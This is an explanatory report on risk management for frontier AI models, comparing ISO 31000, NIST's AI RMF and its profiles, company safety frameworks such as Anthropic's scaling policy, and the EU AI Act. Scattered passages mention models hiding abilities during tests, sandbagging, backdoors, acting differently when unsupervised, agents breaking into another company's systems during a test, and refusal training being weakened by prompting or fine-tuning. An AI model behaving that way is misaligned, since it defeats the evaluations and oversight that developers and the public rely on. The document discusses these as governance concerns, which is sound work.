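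*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a useful test, and Anthropic has had trouble writing a threshold for automated AI research that passes it. In February 2026 the company described the threshold in terms of compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either faster progress overall or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant faster progress. In July it revised the threshold again, so that a steady pace of progress would not count even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

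METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier gave Anthropic's assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole, but they show how much a finding that the threshold has been met depends on how it is interpreted.

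ISO 31000 allows an organization to amend its criteria as it learns, but late changes can defeat the purpose of setting them early. Anthropic's July revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for its next risk report. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the revision clarified the criteria or relaxed them. A numerical limit, such as one in a billion, is much harder to reinterpret.

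### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. It is a sensible measure for a single decision. For example, if criminals can already get equally good help from a rival's model, a developer prevents little harm by withholding its own. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, as long as the developer states the increase in absolute terms. A percentage alone can mislead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

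When a new model's risk is judged against existing models, the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose all developers follow a rule that a new model may raise expected losses by at most 20% compared with the models already on sale. If losses start at $1 million a year and each release adds the full 20%, they reach about $2.5 million after five releases and about $6.2 million after ten, although every release complied with the rule. If the limit were measured against the original $1 million, the second release would break the rule, because losses would be 44% above the baseline.

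Competition makes this worse. A developer might include in its baseline the risk it expects from its rivals' next models. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new biological weapons, where it suggests comparing a team's needs with those in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for a single release decision as the real world grows less like it.

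General risk standards don't resolve this. Under ISO 31000, an organization decides how it will measure the level of risk, and a careful one might choose either baseline. The choice matters less for most products, such as valves, because one manufacturer's new product doesn't make the next manufacturer's look safer by comparison.

### What companies and standards bodies can learn from each other

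In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared ISO's standards with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies' frameworks are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. The table lists the main differences they found.

| Step | Stronger in the company frameworks | Stronger in the standards |
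|---|---|---|
| Organization | Incident reports and testing by outsiders | Enough resources, separate management and oversight, continual improvement |
| Criteria | Thresholds for particular dangers | Reasons for the criteria, consistent measurement, combinations of risks |
| Identification | Named catastrophic risks and threat scenarios | A broad search that records the limits of knowledge |
| Analysis | Early signs that trigger deeper tests, and models tested with added tools | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity |
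| Evaluation | Outcomes fixed in advance, such as "do not release" | Comparison before and after safeguards, with a record of the reasoning |
| Treatment | Misuse filters, further training, staged release | A justified plan for the safeguards and a check of the residual risk |

Most of the right-hand column would apply equally to a waterworks and an AI company, but most of the middle column requires knowledge of how models behave. This supports the view that the general text can be used to find missing steps, while specialists have to supply the methods. Incident reporting and outside testing are exceptions, because ISO could add both to a general standard without mentioning AI.

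The companies also differed. Microsoft compared the risk before and after safeguards, Meta assessed residual risk before deciding on release, and OpenAI explained how it would judge whether its safeguards were enough. Anthropic gave one of the clearer reasons for its thresholds, which it modelled loosely on US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the same tier represented the same level of risk for different dangers. They compared published documents, and the companies may do more in private.

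### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Ziosi and colleagues used the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed the company to deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

The main change concerns acceptable risk. Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not yet happened.

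Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on how close competitors are. For example, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

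In other respects the policy has moved closer to ISO's process. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the company relies partly on marginal risk when the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must describe how its models compare with its competitors' and how this affected the decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make a shifting baseline easier to notice, but they don't limit how far it can shift.

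In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but points out that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it concerns what one company can achieve and doesn't make the total risk acceptable to the people exposed to it. They would need a limit that applies to every developer. The EU's code of practice partly meets that need by having its signatories define in advance which risks they will accept.

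### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to set a capability threshold. To do this, a developer traces a few important routes from the model's capabilities to harm and finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the threshold, and the developer tests the model against it in daily work.

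Company A can do this with the figures from its worked example, in which criminals make 200 attempts a year and 0.5% succeed without AI. Suppose the company decides that its model may add at most one break-in every two years, or 0.5 a year. If the model raises the chance of success to *p*, it adds 200 × (*p* − 0.5%) break-ins a year, which reaches 0.5 when *p* is 0.75%. The company would therefore ask experts what benchmark score corresponds to a 0.75% chance of success and use that score as its threshold.

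Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform the threshold without determining it. A company might keep a threshold that seems too lax if the ability is very beneficial or it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also makes it easier for a company to excuse a lax threshold. They also warn that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack so that no assessor can easily skew the total.

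### Pairing risks with controls

Campos and colleagues pair a key risk indicator, such as a benchmark score, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once a model reaches a given score, the safeguards must meet a given standard to keep the risk within the acceptable limit. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of at least $500 million in damage below 1%.

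For A, let *s* be the share of criminal attempts that its safeguards keep away from the model. Those criminals carry on without its help. The limit then becomes:

200 × (*p* − 0.5%) × (1 − *s*) ≤ 0.5

The table shows the result for three benchmark scores. The scores and the chances that experts attach to them are invented.

| Benchmark score | Chance of success with the model | Added break-ins per year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
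|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 2 | 75% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8 | 94% |

A's first pair is therefore a score of 60% and safeguards that stop 75% of attempts. A can also start from its safeguards and use the formula to work out how capable a model can be. If its best safeguards stop only 80% of attempts, the limit allows a chance of success of up to 1.75%, so a model that scores 80% is too capable to deploy. Campos and colleagues would have A pause development until its safeguards were good enough.

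The pair also shows why A has to monitor conditions outside the company. If the model attracts beginners who make another 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, then without safeguards it adds 4 break-ins a year instead of 2. The safeguards must then stop 87.5% of attempts, even though the benchmark score is the same. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend external risk indicators, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.

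Most of the uncertainty is in the expert judgment that turns a score into a chance of success, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links remain hard to establish. The benchmark also has to be replaced once it becomes too easy for models, as Cybench has. The pair is still an improvement on a capability threshold alone, because a critic can see which number to dispute. Under ISO 31000, a team sets criteria and considers existing controls, so the pairing fits within the general process, but few readers would think of it from the text alone.

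### When a safeguard isn't running

A control indicator is useful only if it covers the whole system. Suppose A's filter stops 95% of attempts in tests, but a quarter of attempts arrive through a channel that the filter doesn't check. The filter then stops about 71% of all attempts, which is below the required 75%.

Something similar happened at Anthropic, which uses classifiers (models that check conversations) to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

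Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from elsewhere. The search found little sign of widespread misuse, although it could have missed some. ISO's general instruction to check that controls work would have been enough to prompt someone to look for this gap, but only someone familiar with the system would know that one setting could disable both the filter and the record that would show it was missing.

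### Treating a model

ISO 31000's options of avoiding, reducing, sharing and accepting a risk all apply to models, but some work differently. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up with development. In ISO's terms, the company was temporarily avoiding the risks of release. This avoidance is less complete than a waterworks' decision not to install a chlorine tank, because the developer still has the model and may be using it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) to be less likely in customers' use than in its own.

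ISO/IEC's safety guide ranks ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works in practice more like a removable guard than safe design, even though the safeguard is inside the model. Users can sometimes get around it through prompting, and anyone with the weights can weaken it through further training, sometimes by accident. A developer that judged the risk acceptable because it counted refusal training as safe design would be relying on the wrong comparison.

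Developers therefore combine safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers: limits on who gets access, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower checks for patterns of misuse, and a rapid response when someone gets past the others. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 rarely mention such measures. In a 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider world.

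Publishing a model's weights removes several of these options. A can't filter requests that run on someone else's computer, so *s* in its formula is zero. The highest acceptable chance of success is then 0.75%, compared with 1.75% for a model behind safeguards that stop 80% of attempts. A would therefore need a much stricter capability threshold for publishing weights than for selling access. It should also leave a margin, because users may later make the model more capable with new tools or training, and A can't take the weights back. Theft of the weights would create the same situation, which is why Campos and colleagues include protection against theft among their control indicators.

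After treating a risk, a developer has to judge the residual risk. Anthropic's risk report does this for misalignment through a series of claims, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". ISO 31000 permits judgments in words, but a reader can't easily compare "unlikely" with a numerical limit like those used in nuclear safety, or combine several such claims.

### When an update reopens the assessment

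Unlike an aircraft, which creates most of its danger in flight, a model can create risks during training, and its developer may change it many times after release. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both risk and control indicators throughout training and deployment. An update can affect either the risk or the control side of A's pair. Better tools might raise the chance of a successful attack from 1.5% to 2%, and the safeguards would then have to stop 83% of attempts instead of 75%. The old filter might also work differently on a new version.

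As with newly found hazards, defenders of ISO 31000 can reply that monitoring and review already cover updates. But the standard does not specify how large a change should trigger a new assessment, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is hard to work out in advance. The company first planned to evaluate its models every three months. It completed one round three days late and concluded that the schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In October 2024 it changed the trigger for a full assessment to either a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also accounts for more efficient training methods) or six months of improvements made after training.

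Anthropic's current policy also requires a separate analysis whenever the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For models used only internally, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has covered. A general standard could hardly have specified a fourfold increase in computing power, and if it had, the number might already be out of date. But Anthropic found the problem with its schedule by reviewing its own process, as ISO 31000 recommends.

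## Adding foundation-model guidance to the general frameworks

A trigger such as a fourfold increase in computing power is too specific for a general standard, but developers still need that kind of detail. NIST puts it in profiles, which are separate documents that explain what the outcomes in the AI RMF's Core mean for one setting, application or technology. When the technology changes, NIST can in principle replace the profile without changing the Core.

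In the roadmap that accompanies AI RMF 1.0, NIST describes several kinds of profile. Some cover a sector, such as hiring or lending, and some compare an organization's current practice with the practice it wants. Cross-sectoral profiles cover activities or technologies that many sectors share, such as cloud services, procurement and large language models. AI RMF 1.0 gives the same examples, so NIST expected from the beginning that language models would need more than the Core. NIST also encourages other organizations and individuals to write their own profiles.

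### NIST's generative AI profile

The main official example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a generative AI profile usually called AI 600-1. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write it, and NIST published it the following July. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or other content, and in the profile the term generally means generative foundation models.

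NIST starts with twelve risks that it considers "unique to or exacerbated by" this technology:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, or false content that a model presents with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- leaks and misuse of personal data;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform;
- poor arrangements between people and AI, including over-reliance and emotional entanglement;
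- misinformation and disinformation;
- easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the models themselves;
- intellectual property violations;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- components from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly checked.

The rest of the profile consists mostly of 212 suggested actions, which NIST files under 49 of the Core's 72 subcategories. NIST gives each action an identifier and tags it with the risks it addresses. GV-1.3-003, for example, is the third action under Govern 1.3, which covers matching the amount of risk management to the organization's risk tolerance. The action is for a developer to write a test plan before building a highly capable model, so that the developer can check periodically for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.

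Some of the profile's actions fill gaps in the general text. When Bank B fine-tunes Company A's model on old customer conversations, it may weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it. The Core calls for B to test its system, but the profile adds, under Measure 2.7, a check that fine-tuning hasn't compromised safety and security controls. B first has to find that action among the profile's 212. NIST warns that actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, and leaves each organization to work out which ones apply to it.

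The coverage is uneven because NIST's working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from and who changed it). The profile has no actions under Map 1.5, where an organization sets its risk tolerances, or Manage 1.1, where it decides whether to go ahead, although developers need help with both. NIST partly addresses them under Govern 1.3, where it suggests minimum thresholds for approving deployment and a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk.

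NIST also focused on risks for which it had empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. None of the twelve risks covers a model that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, or one that hides its abilities during a test. Requiring evidence is reasonable for a government agency, but it keeps a risk off the list until someone has documented it.

The actions have stayed useful longer than the background information. In 2024 NIST reported that language models offered minimal help beyond a search engine in planning a biological attack, and that they could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities. Less than two years later, models were taking over entire simulated company networks. A developer that relied on NIST's description would have underestimated the danger, but might have noticed the change if it had also followed the action on periodic testing.

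### The Berkeley profile

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, written by a University of California team, is mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models, including those that publish their weights and those that keep a model for internal use. The team expects companies that build on these models to use only some of the guidance. The profile does not cover small, single-purpose AI systems.

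It picks out nine priority steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile. The central step is to check all the others before each go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or deployment. By then the developer should have:

- taken on the risk management tasks that it is best placed to do;
- set thresholds for unacceptable risk;
- identified foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses;
- considered whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts;
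- used red teams, which attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses;
- tracked important risks even if it can't yet measure them;
- put controls in place throughout the model's life;
- reported risk factors to customers, regulators and others.

The AI RMF already states or implies most of these steps. Its Core already calls for documenting risks that an organization cannot measure, for example. Part of the Berkeley team's contribution is to identify which steps matter most, which NIST doesn't do for its 212 actions, and to tie them to a decision, so that a developer that hasn't set a risk threshold can see that it isn't ready to decide.

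The profile is also firmer than NIST about release. NIST suggests that developers consider a staged release, in which they widen access gradually. The Berkeley team recommends that any developer planning to make its weights downloadable do a staged release first, because it can't take the weights back afterward.

The team recommends scaling up in increments during development and testing the model after each one. Citing Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics, it also advises developers to look for partial abilities in smaller models, while they still have time to respond.

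Version 1.1, from January 2025, expands the guidance on several risks missing from NIST's twelve. These include sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), situational awareness (including awareness of being tested), and the possibility that developers won't be able to remove a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). NIST had published its profile only six months earlier, so the difference is probably due more to how much evidence each team required than to new discoveries.

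In 2023 Barrett and colleagues tested version 1.0 on four models: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated fulfilment of each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. They used only public information and rated finished models, whereas a developer would use the profile during development. A poor rating could therefore mean that the developer had skipped a step or had published little about it. The trial shows that outsiders can apply the steps to real models, which is useful to a regulator or a customer, but it provides no evidence that following the steps makes a model safer. The team published a second trial, on newer models, with version 1.1.

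### One outcome in three layers

Map 5.1 is a good place to compare the layers because an organization first estimates the likelihood and size of each impact there. The Core's text for this outcome is 48 words long. NIST's generative AI profile adds six actions, and the Berkeley profile has about five pages on the category that contains it.

| Layer | Wording | What Company A would do |
|---|---|---|
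| AI RMF Core | Document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", using expected use, past uses in similar contexts, incident reports, outside feedback or other data | Put an estimate beside each entry in its risk register |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Use red teams or similar exercises "to identify anomalous or unforeseen failure modes"; rank harms such as deepfakes and tampered content; consider telling users that they are dealing with AI | Attack the model before release and check whether its watermarks survive |
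| Berkeley profile | Identify whether the model could have "significant, severe, or catastrophic impacts" through correlated bias, correlated failures, damage to trust or democracy, high-impact misuse, manipulation of people or loss of control | Look for each of these six routes to large-scale harm, even if nothing like it has happened before |

Most of the sources the Core names concern past uses and reported incidents, and a new model has few of either. "Other data" could include anything, so the Core permits everything in the lower rows, but few readers would think of those items from that phrase alone.

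Correlated failure shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 products use A's model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious breach. If the causes are unrelated, there will be about ten breaches in a typical year. But suppose the only possible cause is a flaw in the model, which criminals have a 1% chance per year of discovering. Then most years will have no breaches, and about one year in a hundred will have 1,000 at once. In both cases, the likelihood and magnitude of a breach are the same for each product, and the long-run average is about ten breaches a year. A team could follow the Core and document all of these numbers without noticing that every product might fail at the same time.

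The added layers still don't tell A how to arrive at the 1%, so the profiles are not the bottom layer either.

### ISO's additions for generative AI

ISO and IEC are taking a similar approach, with an amendment to their AI vocabulary and a new document on generative AI risks.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment to the 2022 vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, defines large language models, prompts and other terms that have since become common. It describes a foundation model as one that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks". The Stanford researchers who introduced the term made training on broad data part of the definition. The ISO/IEC draft puts the training method in a note about what is typical, so the definition would still apply if developers used a different method. Another note states that people can use a foundation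 model for tasks that don't involve generating anything. Guidance on generative AI might not cover a hospital that uses one only to classify X-rays, for example.

Voting on the draft ended in November 2025, and the European edition is forecast for March 2027. If that date holds, the formal definition will come more than five years after the Stanford paper.

The new risk document began with ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a Chinese proposal from April of that year. Its gap analysis finds that ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, lacks objectives and risk sources for generative AI, and that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks controls for generative AI risks. It also finds that no existing ISO standard identifies who in the supply chain is responsible for addressing these risks, a question Company A and Bank B had to settle themselves.

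An outline from June 2024 lists eight objectives for generative AI systems. It labels only two as new: avoiding catastrophic threats from the knowledge that models generate, and making sure that generated content is accurate. Three others refine objectives for conventional AI (human autonomy, privacy and copyright, and security), and the last three are the same as before but with a bigger impact (avoiding large-scale manipulation, transparency, and fairness). By this count, most of the general list carries over, which is some evidence for keeping it and adding to it. But the count depends on how the outline classifies each concern. It places models that learn to behave differently when unsupervised under human autonomy, and so counts them as a refinement, although they are a large change from conventional AI.

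The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* set targets of August 2025 for a committee draft and January 2027 for publication. According to the Serbian standards body, the project reached the committee-draft stage on 8 May 2026, almost nine months late. ISO's project page also lists it at that stage.

### Why consensus standards take years

A delay of nine months is not unusual for this kind of work. In June 2025, Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* reported on 50 interviews with people who write or use AI standards, focusing on fairness in language models. ISO committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, and the interviewees gave several reasons why AI is hard to standardise in that time.

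Standards committees work by consensus, which is hard to reach when experts haven't settled on a method. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants, because they can compare how many people from each group get an interview. A language model produces text for thousands of purposes, so there is no single outcome to compare.

Wider participation makes the process fairer but slower. Some interviewees said that many participants cannot attend consistently, so newcomers reopen topics the committee had nearly agreed on. One estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is as long as ISO's shortest schedule.

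Some of the companies with the most relevant knowledge, including OpenAI, are largely absent from standards committees. Railway companies have a commercial reason to agree on a gauge, because their trains can't otherwise use each other's tracks. An AI model works well without a risk standard, so its developer has less reason to spend years on a committee.

Differences in values between countries are another difficulty. One interviewee noted that a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. The outline for ISO's generative AI document calls for content to align with "mainstream social values", but the committee that must agree on the document has 45 participating countries.

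ISO can speed up standard-setting by letting an outside organization draft a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even this slow compared with the pace of AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. They recommend that ISO and similar bodies limit themselves to "trailing-edge" problems, meaning established ones that good management procedures can address. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes would handle "leading-edge" problems, such as how to test the newest models. They argue that advanced AI needs more detailed specifications beneath the standard, whereas a shipping container can be built and tested from a standard that gives its dimensions and performance requirements.

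They caution that one case study cannot represent every area of AI, and fairness is probably harder to agree on than how to protect model weights from theft. But ISO uses the same schedules for both. NIST, which doesn't need votes from dozens of countries, published its generative AI profile about nine months after the executive order.

### Infrastructure and agents

NIST is adding a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan on 7 April in a concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. The profile is meant to direct operators to suitable practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. It will cover requirements that matter more in a power station than in an office, including predictable behaviour, explanations for decisions and the ability to fail safely.

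One of their examples is an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks by itself, within guardrails that the operator has tested. Suppose a supplier offers the waterworks such an agent, built on Company A's model. A language model's answers are partly random, which the ISO proposal lists as a feature of generative AI. The infrastructure profile will address the need for deterministic behaviour. The waterworks might decide that the agent can investigate an attack but that only conventional software can close a valve. NIST's generative AI profile would lead to that decision less directly, because it doesn't focus on physical equipment. A sector profile can therefore add guidance that a technology profile lacks, and the waterworks will need both.

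Neither of the foundation-model profiles offers much help with agents. Autonomous agents appear only once in NIST's 212 actions, in a list of security concerns. Another action involves observing how a system interacts with outside networks, but it is mainly about content provenance. In version 1.1, the Berkeley team listed agentic AI as a topic for future versions. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. The Core's principles of monitoring deployed systems and being able to shut them down were relevant, but a developer would still have had to work out how to contain a group of agents during an evaluation.

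### Whether the method works

The Berkeley team could add NIST's new actions within six months when it updated its profile, because the Berkeley and NIST profiles organize their guidance by the same subcategories. The team also published a document that matches its guidance to ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU's AI Act. With this common structure, a company that already uses the AI RMF can adopt either profile without reorganizing its risk management, and an auditor can look for the same outcomes in a bank and an AI laboratory.

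Sharing a structure also makes every profile dependent on the Core. NIST is revising the AI RMF, and if it moves or renumbers subcategories, other organizations will have to revise their profiles too. Political changes can also affect profiles. NIST's generative AI profile took its definition of generative AI from the 2023 executive order, which the next president revoked six months after the profile came out. The revocation removed the profile's stated legal basis, though the profile remained available and Texas has since referred to it in legislation.

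The number of documents is a more immediate problem. To assess its agent, the waterworks might consult the AI RMF, the generative AI profile and the infrastructure profile. If it also follows ISO, it would add ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and eventually the new guidance on generative AI. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that the number of overlapping standards and similar documents was overwhelming, and that the overlap was one reason for low adoption. Large developers can employ people to compare the documents, but a water utility with one person responsible for AI will probably choose just one, which may not cover the important points.

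Profiles also trail the technology, though by less than formal standards do. The Berkeley team hoped for annual updates, and version 1.1 appeared about 14 months after version 1.0. Its list of example frontier models dates from August 2024 and includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annual updates are frequent enough for advice on who should approve a release, but not for details such as test budgets and benchmark scores. It would make sense to put those details in technical documents that can be revised more often, though this adds another layer of guidance.

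There is little direct evidence on whether any of this reduces harm. NIST's roadmap lists measuring the AI RMF's effectiveness as one of its priorities, and NIST plans to develop methods for this with specialists in program evaluation. Until there are studies of effectiveness, the argument for profiles depends on comparisons like the one for Map 5.1, which can show that a profile would prompt a team to look for a danger but not that the team would deal with it well.

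## Separate rules for models in the European Union

NIST's profiles are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets separate legal duties for models. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, covered AI systems and their uses. Legislators added the duties for models later, after a dispute over whether the law should regulate a technology at all.

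### One law, two tracks

The first track covers AI systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from minimal risk to uses that the EU bans, such as social scoring. The high-risk level includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, called the provider, must run a risk management process for it.

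Article 9 of the Act sets out this process. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It estimates those risks, along with risks from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nearly every step resembles one in ISO 31000.

Bank B's customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk, so B would mainly have to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. If B built a system on the same model to decide who gets a loan, B would have to go through the whole process. B could do that for a known use like this one, but Company A could not do it for the model itself.

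The second track covers general-purpose AI models and is based on what a model can do. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

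The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through products built on the model. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Wang and colleagues' objection that computing power is a poor guide to harm applies to this threshold, but a provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

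The guidelines also partly settle who is responsible for a modified model. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so Bank B would not take on a model provider's duties, even if its fine-tuning had weakened A's safeguards.

### The dispute of 2023

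OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the Commission's proposal. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models. That autumn Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, explored a version with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications. They opposed untested rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards describing their models' capabilities and limitations, and would face no penalties at first. The French and German governments also had an industrial interest, since each hoped that a domestic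 developer, Mistral AI or Aleph Alpha, would catch up with its American rivals.

The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules for the most powerful models. Supporters of such rules argued that regulating only applications would impose duties on companies that couldn't carry them out. A small software firm can't inspect the data behind someone else's model or repair a flaw in its weights, whereas the developer can fix the flaw once for everyone. Supporters also doubted that companies would keep promises they could break without penalty.

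Rules for applications would also not reach a criminal who uses a model to write malware. The three governments had a stronger argument when they called the rules untested, because in 2023 nobody had much experience assessing the risks of a general-purpose model.

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a compromise. The Parliament got binding duties for models, backed by fines, but the heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which preserves part of what the three governments wanted. The law still regulates AI systems according to their use, with models as an exception.

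### A draft standard for AI systems

Article 9 leaves out most of the practical detail of risk management. As is usual in EU product law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply this detail in harmonised standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers.

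CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, then looks for hazards in the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and technical characteristics. It estimates and evaluates the risks, applies controls in an order of preference, and judges each residual risk and the overall residual risk. It must also keep collecting information after the system is on the market.

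Under the draft, the criteria for acceptable risk must be objective, but the provider chooses the levels. A bank that makes loan decisions with AI would have to state how many wrongful refusals it considers acceptable, and the standard would not set that number.

Much of the draft's vocabulary comes from existing standards, including ISO 14971 for medical devices. Its notes on misuse state more explicitly than the definition in ISO/IEC's safety guide that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. This makes it harder for a provider to leave deliberate attackers out of its scope. The draft's definition also covers behaviour that results from interaction with other AI systems, which is useful now that many products contain several.

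### Whose risk the standard manages

CEN-CENELEC's draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", whereas ISO 31000 and its AI companion, ISO/IEC 23894, start from the organization's own objectives.

Suppose a bank's lending system unfairly refuses 300 people a year. If 1 in 100 of them complains successfully, and each successful complaint costs the bank €20,000, the bank can expect to pay 300 × 0.01 × €20,000 = €60,000 a year. Correcting the system would cost €200,000 a year. A bank that considered only its own finances could follow ISO 31000 and accept the risk. Under the European draft, the harm to all 300 people counts, whether or not they complain. ISO 31000 would lead to the same result only if the bank had made fair treatment one of its objectives.

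The Commission's Joint Research Centre had asked for this change. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* observes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals. It adds that documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain only guidance, so as they stand they couldn't support one even if they defined risk differently. The draft standard does have a short annex on ISO 31000.

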